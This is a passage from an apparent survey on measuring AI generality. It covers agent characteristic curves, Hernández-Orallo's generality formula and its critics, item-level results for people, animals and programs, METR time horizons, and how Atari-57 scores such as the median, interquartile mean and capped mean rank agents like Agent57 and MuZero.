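*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, or *M*/Ψ. Generality is again 1/*S*. This is a variance around the agent's own average, multiplied by its capability, whereas the 2021 formula measures the distance from a clean step that begins at zero.

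Neither paper compares the two formulas. The figures below are a new calculation, which applies both to the four agents.

| Agent | Spread, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Spread, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| B | 5 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| D | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.31 |

A is now less general than C, although both have clean steps and A solves everything that C solves. A is also as general as D, which solves exactly the tasks that A fails. A's and D's successes each fill a band five levels wide, and a variance around the average measures the width of the band, not its position. An agent that solved only the tasks between levels 9 and 10 would have a generality of about 3.5, higher than any of the four. Dividing by capability to get an ordinary variance doesn't help, because A and D still tie and C still scores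 higher.

This contradicts Dhar and colleagues' interpretation that a small spread means success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. Their version of the formula also fails both requirements for a separate measure of generality, since it gives a high score to a specialist in hard tasks and lowers the score of an agent like C when that agent improves. Returning to the original formula easily fixes the mistake, and their argument that evaluators should look at the shape of the curve doesn't depend on the mistaken version.

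The rest of their formal case is less convincing. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for all three sports, the second focuses on handball and badminton and fails at polo, and the third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" that no single set of numbers can capture. They take the first engineer's success to show that generality needs no fixed set of tasks. But that engineer also has a fixed set, which includes polo, and could fail at a fourth sport in the same way. They also offer a theorem that training on *n* tasks instead of one tightens a bound on the error by a factor of about √*n*. The theorem concerns average error, so it supports generality in their first sense but has no bearing on the shape of the curve.

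### How much the difficulty function decides

Even the original formula's result depends on the difficulty function. If an evaluator stretches or compresses the difficulty scale without reordering the tasks, a clean step remains a clean step, a flat curve remains flat, and D remains at −1. Most real agents fall between these cases, and changing the scale can change how they rank.

Suppose agent E solves half the tasks up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder. Agent F solves everything up to 6, half the tasks from 6 to 9, and nothing harder. Their spreads are 2 and 1.5, so F is more general. Replacing each difficulty *h* with *h*²/10 keeps the tasks in order and the scale from 0 to 10, but the spreads become 0.8 and 2.25, so E is more general. The ranking by normalised generality also reverses.

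Hernández-Orallo acknowledges in *I.G* that changing the scale changes the area. He prefers scales whose units add up meaningfully, and his main candidate is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find a solution by systematic search. Each extra unit then means twice as much search. The principle is reasonable, but nobody can calculate this number for most practical tests. He accepts cruder substitutes, including human failure rates and, in games, the strength of the opponent.

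Extrinsic difficulty, which depends on a pool of other agents, can reverse the result. Suppose the evaluator ranks tasks by how many agents in the pool fail them, and someone adds a thousand copies of D to the pool. The tasks above 5 become the easy ones. D's normalised generality rises to 1 and A's falls to −1, although neither agent has changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn of this problem because software is easy to copy, and recommend measuring difficulty from the tasks themselves where possible.

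The spread also depends on the range of difficulties tested. If B improves by three levels on a test that stops at 10, it solves everything up to 3 and half of the rest. Its spread falls from 5 to 3.5 because the test cuts off the difficult end of its curve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore want every test to include tasks so easy that all agents solve them and tasks so hard that none do.

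Multiple-choice tests can't meet that condition, because guessing keeps success above zero however hard the questions are. An agent that solves every question up to difficulty 5 and then guesses among four options has a spread of 2.2 on a scale that ends at 10. Extending the scale to 20 raises the spread to 6.5. Hernández-Orallo addresses this in *I.G* by counting a task as solved only if the agent's expected success on it passes a threshold, such as 70 per cent. The guesses then count as failures, and the spread is 0 on both scales.

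The threshold also resolves an ambiguity about B, which could be selective, always solving the same half of the tasks at each level, or unreliable, solving every task half the time. The 2021 measure uses average success, so it gives a spread of 5 in both cases. With the threshold, a selective B keeps that spread, while an unreliable B counts as having solved nothing. But the evaluator has to run each task several times to estimate the agent's chance of success.

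### A perfect score on mazes

An agent that solves every maze up to a certain difficulty and none above it has a normalised generality of 1, even if it can only solve mazes, because the formula does not take the variety of tasks into account.

The measure registers neglected domains if they are in the test, but only in proportion to their share of the tasks. Suppose the tasks at each difficulty level come equally from ten domains, and an agent solves everything up to level 5 in nine of them and nothing in the tenth. Its normalised generality is still 0.91. If the difficulty function instead rates every task in the neglected domain above 5, the agent's failures there look like a lack of capability, and its normalised generality is exactly 1.

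Hernández-Orallo concedes in *I.G* that a system can be general within a test and highly specialised with respect to everything outside it. His theoretical answer is to build variety into the way tasks are generated. The evaluator picks a level of difficulty, draws a solution at random from all the solutions at that level, and generates a task which that solution solves. Because every solution is equally likely, one kind can dominate a level only if most of the possible solutions are of that kind. But tasks generated from random programs may be as remote from practical work as the ones Legg and Veness used.

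For ordinary tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the shape of the curve as something to establish before asking in which domains an agent specialises.

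## What item-by-item results show about people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure of generality to people, apes, rats, chess programs and flower classifiers. For each group they report the average normalised generality and its correlation with capability. A correlation close to 0 would mean that neither could be predicted from the other, and one close to 1 would mean that measuring generality adds little once an evaluator knows capability.

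With the stray square root removed, normalised generality is twice the gap between the average difficulty of an agent's failures and that of its successes, divided by the length of the difficulty scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a value of 0.3 means the failures are on average 1.5 levels harder than the successes.

| Test | Test-takers | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
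| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Letter series | The same people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |

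### Mazes and letter series

In the maze test, people trace a route through a lattice and succeed if they collect as many yellow dots as possible. Each person got 23 mazes. About 13 per cent of the people had negative generality, meaning that the mazes they failed were on average easier than the ones they solved. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people followed strategies that suit only some mazes, such as collecting the nearest dots or staying in the middle.

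Luck is another possible explanation. Someone who solves about half of 23 evenly spaced mazes, and whose long-run generality is 0.31, would still get a negative value about 8 per cent of the time. Random error in either measure also pulls a correlation towards zero, so capability and generality may be more closely related in these people than the correlation of 0.03 suggests.

The maze results illustrate the difference between individual generality and the *g* factor. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variation between people, so the group had no strong general factor, but some individuals were very general.

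The letter series were 35 items from the C-test. Its complexity ratings use no data about people, yet people reliably did better on the items rated as simple. More capable people also tended to be more general.

The programs show most clearly that a system can be highly capable without being very general. Two of them, repdiff and alternate, look for arithmetic progressions. Both reached a high capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series with other patterns. MagicHaskeller, which writes programs from examples and was not designed specifically for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both measures.

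The programs at the bottom give the same letter as the answer to every item. Most had low generality, but the one that always answers "a" did not, because a few easy series happen to continue with that letter. Evidently, a useless program can look general by getting a few easy items right by chance.

### Rats, monkeys and neural networks

In the odour test, a rat must tell a new odour from one it has already smelled, as the number of odours to remember grows to as many as 72. Researchers usually score the rat by its span, the number of correct responses in a row from the start, minus one. Scoring this way assumes that the rat remembers everything up to some limit and then fails.

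Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found nothing like that. Most rats had almost flat curves, with a slight decline that began early and continued late. A rat that is right 90 per cent of the time, however many odours it has met, would make its first mistake after nine correct responses on average and score a span of about 8, even though it would do just as well with 70 odours to remember. The analysis therefore casts doubt on the idea that these rats have a fixed memory span, which makes it useful even to researchers with no interest in generality.

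In the object recognition experiment, test-takers saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two undistorted images matched it. People came first on both capability and generality, followed by one of the neural networks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design alone might have caused it. The images covered a small range of difficulty, so the curve of any group that did well on most of them reached the end of the scale and looked like a steep fall there. The correlation also rests on only eight points, because the experiment pooled 1,472 people into one point and five macaques into another.

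The easiest images are more informative. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on them, while every network sometimes scored below that. At least for this generation of networks, the weakness was on easy images, and an average score would not reveal that.

### The same answers with a different difficulty function

The iris data set, a standard exercise in machine learning, contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that predict the species, once with each of two definitions of difficulty. Under the first, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. Under the second, it was difficult if a decision tree had to apply many tests to classify it.

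More capable classifiers were less general under the first difficulty function but slightly more general under the second. Switching functions also changed the most capable classifier from a neural network to a linear discriminant, and the most general one from a type of decision tree to a support vector machine, even though the classifiers' answers stayed the same. The results could therefore support the claim that better classifiers are less general or the claim that they are more general, depending on how difficulty is defined.

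Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived difficulty from the results when they had no intrinsic measure of it. For most of their video-game data and for 53 orangutans, they turned each task into a series of thresholds, which served as items ranging from matching the bottom-ranked agents (easy) to matching the top-ranked ones (hard). Measured this way, the groups had average generalities of 0.74 to 0.83.

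These values are less impressive than they look. An agent that passes a high threshold on a task also passes all the lower ones, so its curve can never rise. If an agent's rank on each task were assigned at random, its success would fall in a straight line from the easiest threshold to the hardest, and its normalised generality would be 0.67. Comparing 0.74 for the orangutans with 0.31 for people on mazes would therefore be a mistake.

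For chess, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured difficulty by the opponent's final score in the tournament. They say that programs were more general at the 2015 championship in Leiden, where no low-ranked program beat a high-ranked one, than at the 2005 championship in Reykjavik. But their summary table shows lower generality for Leiden (0.41) than for Reykjavik (0.73). Both of Leiden's figures in the table, 0.41 and 0.32, are identical to those for the letter series, so a copying error seems likely.

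Across all the tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The results for letter series and images support this. However, in an abstract test of learning from rewards, simple Q-learning programs were more general than people at a similar level of capability. The evidence that people are more general overall is weak, but there is better evidence that generality differs from capability, mainly from programs like repdiff, whose specialisation is easy to explain.

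### Are the best methods the most general?

In the 1920s Spearman noticed that the correlations between mental tests were weaker among more able people. In one comparison the average correlation was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. This pattern became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. It suggests that able people owe more of their success to specialised skills. Critics reply that able people may find most of the questions easy, which leaves less variation to explain.

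Hernández-Orallo asked in 2019 whether the same holds for AI. If it does, progress might come from accumulating specialized tricks, and the best systems would be less general than mediocre ones. He used the results of the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games that were new to them. Each program attempted each game's five levels five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts. The programs received no rules in advance but could try out moves in a simulator.

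Success at one task barely predicted success at another, with an average correlation of only 0.106. Hernández-Orallo found no clear trend in this correlation when he compared groups of weaker and stronger programs. He then tried to match each group with tasks of suitable difficulty, but the games' level numbers had almost no relation to success, so he used failure rates instead. With this measure, the correlation rose slightly with ability, but the trend was statistically significant in only two of the six ways of grouping the programs. The correlation for the five best programs on the 53 hardest tasks was about 0.13. He concluded that there were no diminishing returns, but that the best programs were "not really general-purpose game players".

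His second experiment gives a reason to distrust even small positive correlations. He generated 400 random programs and ran each in 256 simulated worlds. Each world was a ring of 21 cells containing zeros and ones that changed according to a fixed rule. Each program moved around the ring, could alter cells, and earned reward for having ones nearby. The average correlation between worlds was 0.125, slightly higher than in the competition, although nobody had designed these programs to do anything.

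Hernández-Orallo suspected that the scoring rule produced the correlation, because a program that happens to write ones will do well in almost every world. When he reversed the rewards in half the worlds and let the programs observe their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004. An apparent general ability can therefore come from a shared way of scoring.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo calculated generality for each program separately instead of correlating tasks, using results from the same competition and from about 40 methods for playing Atari games. The correlation between ability and generality was −0.03 in the competition and −0.16 for Atari. They took this as reassurance that progress on the two benchmarks had not reduced generality.

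This reassurance is limited because they used the variance formula that gives the highest score to an agent that fails every easy task and solves every hard one. Their difficulty scale, which they estimated from the methods' own results, also had some oddities. It ranked Tennis as the hardest Atari game, yet weaker methods were more likely than stronger ones to reach a human score on it. They suggest this is probably because a player can avoid heavy losses by never serving. The same reversal appeared in four of the 41 Atari games they analysed, and in six of the 154 competition tasks.

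### Language models and easy questions

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which in their terms would make the models fairly general but not very capable. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, found a less tidy pattern. It compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions that varied in how difficult people find them, including additions and anagrams.

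The larger models, and those with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers overall. But they still failed on some easy questions, and there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely trust them. They also declined to answer less often, so more of their failures were plausible wrong answers. Capability had risen, but the models did not switch from success to failure at a single level of difficulty, as a perfectly general agent would.

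These models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The study's lasting contribution is its item-by-item method, because a model's average score could rise for years without anyone noticing that the model still got easy items wrong.

### What two time horizons reveal

METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, provides more recent evidence about the shape of the curve. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known figure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

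The calculation produces a type of agent characteristic curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. METR also publishes the 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter because success falls as tasks get longer.

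A single horizon indicates the level of performance, but the ratio of the two indicates how steep the curve is, with a lower ratio meaning a steeper curve. If a model improves so that it handles every task as well as it used to handle tasks half as long, both horizons double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore passes one test for a measure of generality separate from performance, at least on a logarithmic scale. When the ratio is high, the model often fails on tasks much shorter than some of those it completes.

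Toby Ord proposed a useful baseline for this ratio in 2025. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50 per cent horizon as the half-life. The success rate is 80 per cent at 0.32 of the half-life, so the 50 per cent horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon, however good the model is.

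| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's from 2025, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's first estimates, from later that year. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon tripled, but the 80 per cent horizon grew by only about a third. Nearly all the progress was on long tasks. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that GPT-5 was more reliable than Opus 4.5 on tasks under about 20 minutes.

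These models became more capable but less general across difficulty. That would be diminishing returns, which the earlier studies mostly did not find. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model solves a few very long tasks, fitting them flattens the whole curve, which also lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks.

Even an accurate ratio would not identify its cause. A model might follow Ord's rule with a half-life of 1,000 minutes on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Each half alone would give a ratio of 3.1, but together they give horizons of about 112 and 21 minutes, and a ratio of 5.3. A high ratio can therefore come from being good at some kinds of task and bad at others of the same length. It can also come from unreliability on every task. Agent B's results were ambiguous in the same way. METR's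 repeated runs could help to separate the two explanations.

Measurement has since become harder. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the 80 per cent horizon were known exactly, the ratio between the two horizons could vary by a factor of 13. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could not tell where it stops succeeding. METR (2026) says that even its updated task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described METR's latest evaluations of public models and warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues advise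 including tasks that no agent can solve, but this is difficult when the agents improve so fast.

The time a task takes a person may also be an incomplete measure of its difficulty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, whose results a computer can check. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the 80 per cent horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If he is right, two tasks that take an expert equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and a curve based only on tidy tasks will look steeper than one that also includes messy tasks.

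The tasks are also mostly software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred software tasks, and the original set combined software engineering with research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation because AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. It extends the analysis to areas such as self-driving and computer use, but with less robust data.

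## Atari-57 and the scoring of one algorithm across many games

For most of the 2010s, researchers who wanted to show that a learning method was general tested it on Atari 2600 games. The Atari-57 benchmark consists of 57 of these games. A program learns to play each one, and researchers condense its 57 scores into one or two figures. Each game counts as a domain, so the benchmark measures generality across domains. This requires no difficulty function, but researchers must choose how to compare points in Pong with points in Space Invaders, and how to summarise the 57 scores. Both choices affect which program looks most general.

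### A console as a task universe

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons for testing generality on Atari games: they are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent practical problems, and written by somebody other than the experimenters. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that gives a program the screen and the score and lets it choose among the joystick's 18 actions. The games also needed little computing power and could run at up to 100 times normal speed.

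In the original procedure, Bellemare and colleagues avoided tuning their methods to the test games by adjusting them on five games and evaluating them on 50 others, picked at random from 123 suitable ones. One method, DISCO, which was designed to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five training games but much worse on the unseen ones, so the training games alone would have made it look more general than it was.

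Later researchers often ignored this precaution. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that some had chosen their settings using the whole set of games and others had tuned them separately for each game. Such scores are weaker evidence of how a method would do on a game outside the set.

The games also vary less than you might expect from a set of 57. They all have the same controls, a small screen and a running score, so they might all belong to one task family by the definition in *The Relativity of AGI*.

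### Human-normalised scores

The usual way to make the games comparable is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100 per cent. If random play earns 100 points in a game and the human earns 300, an agent that earns 500 scores 2, or 200 per cent.

Bellemare and colleagues instead rescaled their scores against a set of simple programs. They were wary of human scores because people often play without trying to maximise points, and they bring knowledge that a program lacks. Human scores can also distort the scale. In the same paper's data, a beginner averaged −2 points in Boxing, while random play averaged −1. Using that beginner as the reference would make the denominator negative, so every improvement on random play would lower the normalised score. Most later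 work uses a different set of human scores, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015.

Even with a sensible reference, the same normalised score can mean very different things in two games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can exceed 108 per cent. In Beam Rider, one program has reached 27,469 per cent. A perfect Skiing score therefore adds about as much to an average as a 0.4 per cent increase in that program's normalised Beam Rider score.

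### Two agents, five games and six statistics

Suppose two agents get these human-normalised scores on five games:

- Agent X: 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5
- Agent Y: 0, 0, 1.5, 2 and 40

X is slightly better than the human at everything. Y is no better than random play at two games and spectacular at one.

| Statistic | Agent X | Agent Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 | 8.7 | Y |
| Median | 1.3 | 1.5 | Y |
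| Interquartile mean | 1.3 | 1.17 | X |
| Capped mean | 1 | 0.6 | X |
| 5th percentile | 1.12 | 0 | X |
| Games above human level | 5 | 3 | X |

The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five scores, it drops one at each end. The capped mean counts scores above 1 as 1 and scores below 0 as 0. The 5th percentile is near the bottom of the list. With five scores, it is a fifth of the way from the worst score to the second worst.

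If Y's best score rises from 40 to 400, its mean rises from 8.7 to 80.7, while the other five measures in the table stay the same. The median doesn't depend on how high that score is, but it also doesn't show how badly Y does on the two games it fails. It would stay at 1.5 if Y raised both of those scores to 1.4.

Suppose Y now learns one of the games it failed and scores 1.1 there. Its capped mean rises to 0.8, its 5th percentile to 0.22 and its number of games above human level to four. Its interquartile mean rises to 1.53 and overtakes X's, although Y still scores zero on one game. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, so it includes failed games only when they make up more than a quarter of the total.

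The capped mean, the 5th percentile and the count are therefore the most sensitive to neglected games. But they can also rise when an agent improves evenly, so none of them measures breadth alone. Only a capped mean of 100 per cent shows that an agent is broadly capable, because it must then have reached human level on every game.

### From DQN to Agent57

Average scores were misleading from the beginning. When Bellemare and colleagues averaged their rescaled scores across games, the LSH method looked far better than the rest, entirely because of its results in one game, Zaxxon. Taking the median instead removed that advantage. They also plotted each method's coverage at every score threshold, meaning the share of games on which it reached that score.

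In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network that took the screen's pixels as input. They used the same network design and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) for every game. Because the games had different scoring systems, they reduced each reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training. DQN was the first algorithm to reach the human reference on a large share of the games, and it made the human-normalised score standard.

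Researchers then competed to raise the median. Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, reached a median of about 200 per cent and a mean of about 800 per cent. The gap suggests that a few scores were enormous. The median shows that Rainbow at least doubled the human score on about half the games, but not how well it did on the other half.

That half contained some persistent failures. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analysed about 40 methods on 49 Atari games in 2018, and all of the methods scored below the human on seven games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pacman. They also found a correlation of −0.68 between a method's ability and its regularity, the reciprocal of the variance of its scores. More able methods tended to have more uneven results, although variance has the weaknesses described earlier and the study's difficulty-based measure showed no clear trend.

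*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) focused on these failures and reported the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. They argued that the capped mean describes general performance better because it emphasises games where an agent scores below human level. Their comparison includes MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, and Never Give Up (NGU), the agent they built Agent57 on.

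| Statistic | Agent57 | NGU | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 3,422% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,360% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 64% | 0.03% |
| Games above human level | 57 | 51 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but the lowest capped mean. Its score of 27,469 per cent in Beam Rider adds 482 percentage points to its mean, but in Venture it did no better than random play.

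NGU and MuZero each beat the human on 51 of the 57 games, but NGU has the higher capped mean because it did better on its six failures than MuZero did on its own six. The 51 successes contribute 89.5 percentage points to each capped mean. The remaining points imply that NGU averaged about 53 per cent of human level on its failures, while MuZero averaged about 4 per cent and had hardly learned those games at all.

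The hardest games had rewards that were either rare or delayed. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions to earn the first point, so an agent that learns only from points has nothing to learn from. NGU already gave itself extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Skiing, the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent has to connect it with a much earlier action. An older agent, R2D2, could beat the human at Skiing if it gave distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones, but that setting made it unstable across the full set of games.

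Agent57 adds a controller that chooses how much the agent explores and how far ahead it looks during training. In Skiing, the controller quickly chose a long horizon. In several other games, it favored exploration first and later exploited what the agent had found. Adding the same type of controller to a version of R2D2 increased the number of games above human level from 52 to 54.

Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but on Skiing it needed 78 billion, which is about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. If training had stopped at 5 billion frames, Agent57 would have tied with NGU and MuZero at 51 games. Any report of an algorithm's breadth on this benchmark therefore needs to state how much training the algorithm had.

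### Why the field moved to the interquartile mean

The next change of statistic, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), was a response to luck and had little to do with breadth. Two training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores, and most papers reported only three to ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, with two to three hours of play per game. They found that a reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most laboratories could afford. In some cases the published figures probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order.

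"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended the interquartile mean, calculated over all runs on all games together. It resists outliers as the median does, but it averages the middle half of the scores instead of using only the one or two in the middle, so it varies much less from one set of runs to the next.

Discarding the lowest quarter of scores removes important evidence about breadth. An algorithm could score zero on 14 of 57 games and have the same interquartile mean as one that scored just below its next-worst game on all 14, if their other scores were equal. MuZero's six failures would all fall in the discarded quarter, so the interquartile mean would exclude the main evidence that Agent57 was broader.

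Agarwal and colleagues addressed this with a companion statistic, the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. It equals 1 minus the capped mean, calculated over runs, except in how it treats scores below random play. When they compared well-known algorithms on 55 games, the ranking depended on the statistic. Recent algorithms tended to gain on the median and interquartile mean but seemed to do worse on the games that were still below human level, so a higher headline score could coincide with a loss of breadth.

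They also recommended plotting the whole distribution of scores, as Bellemare and colleagues had done. In one such plot, an algorithm called IQN was ahead of Rainbow at thresholds above 200 per cent and behind it at lower ones. A single number would not have shown that neither algorithm was broader at every threshold.

### Is the human reference too weak?

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared the usual human reference with world records in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* Records exist for 58 of the 61 games they considered. If the usual reference is set at 100 per cent, the record holders have a median score of about 4,400 per cent and Rainbow has a median of 200 per cent. Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2 per cent when the records are set at 100 per cent instead, and it beats the record in two games.

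Part of the gap comes from time limits. Many evaluations stopped a game after 30 minutes, and some after five, whereas people set records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long it can play. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and ended a game only when the agent went five minutes without a reward. Under their full set of rules, Rainbow's median score was still only 2.8 per cent of the record.

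Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the human reference scores may underestimate what people can do, but defend them as a standard of reasonable performance. That standard suits a claim about breadth, since a general system need not excel at any game, but it doesn't justify the word "superhuman". They also agree that agents remained far from optimal play in some games.

The human reference scores are uneven as well as low, and the unevenness matters more for measuring breadth. The human's score in Skiing is close to perfect, while in Beam Rider an agent can score hundreds of times higher than the human. An agent that falls below human level only at Skiing may lack a skill the game requires, or Skiing may just have the strictest threshold. Both explanations probably apply to Agent57, which reached human level on Skiing last.

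### Memorised games

The original ALE also started each game in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always produced the same result. A program could therefore do well by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which records the sequences of actions it has tried, follows the best one and occasionally tries a variation. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Their remedy was "sticky actions", which give the console a 25 per cent chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

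| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. This largely answers the suspicion that DQN had only memorised sequences, at least in the five games tested. It also shows that an average over dozens of games can't by itself detect memorisation, because memorising sequences worked on most of them.

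Stricter rules did lower other results. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal when it lost a life. Its median score fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent of the world record, a drop nearly as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions. Because all three changes were made at once, it is unknown how much of the drop came from making the games less predictable. The retest also used only one training run for most games.

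### One algorithm, 57 trained networks

Despite its name, Agent57 is a set of 57 networks, each trained separately on one game. Only the learning algorithm, the network design and the hyperparameters stay the same across games. The algorithm is general in the same sense as a teaching method that works in 57 subjects, with a different pupil learning each one.

Atari-57 scores therefore describe the generality of a learning algorithm, not the breadth of any trained system, because each trained system plays only one game. In the response matrix introduced earlier, each row belongs to an algorithm and each cell to a different network. The same applies to the Atari results of Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. Measuring the breadth of a trained system would require one network that plays many games, as DeepMind's Gato does.

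Hernández-Orallo observes that Atari-playing systems have to relearn from scratch if a game changes slightly, even though the technique behind them is general-purpose. Training from scratch took Toromanoff and colleagues about a week per game on one graphics processor, or more than a year for the full set.

The generality of an algorithm is still worth measuring. Somebody with a new control problem might reasonably prefer a method that has learned 57 games with the same settings to one that needs adjusting for each game. But the evidence for Agent57's generality is weaker than it would have been under the original rule of tuning on five games and testing on the rest. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues knew which games had defeated earlier agents, and they tested each of their improvements on ten of the most challenging. Agent57 showed that one algorithm could learn this set of games, but not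 how well it would have learned others from the same period. Researchers could use the ALE to test that, because the console has hundreds more games.

### Atari since 2025

Work after DQN, Rainbow and Agent57 reduced the amount of practice an agent needs. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a newer agent, MEME, scored about 41,000 in the game Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored about 3,100 after 1 billion frames and needed many more to reach its eventual score of 253,000.

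Researchers still use the games to study learning methods. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the ALE alongside Atari-5, a reduced version with five games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) scores agents on modified versions of the games. It keeps the human-normalised score and the interquartile mean, but first averages scores across each game's variants so that games with more variants don't count for more.

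## Single agents trained on many tasks

Agent57 needed 57 networks to play 57 games. A stronger claim is that one trained network can do many different tasks with the same weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Generality here still means breadth across domains, but it is now a property of a single trained agent.

### One stream of tokens

DeepMind published the best-known early example, Gato, in 2022. A single network with 1.18 billion parameters played Atari games, controlled simulated and real robots, captioned images and held simple conversations. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts the next token in a sequence. In a language model a token is usually a word or part of one. Gato's designers turned everything else into tokens too:

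- Text becomes word fragments, each with a number below 32,000.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses are whole numbers already.
- Joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so Gato scales each to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to one of 1,024 levels.

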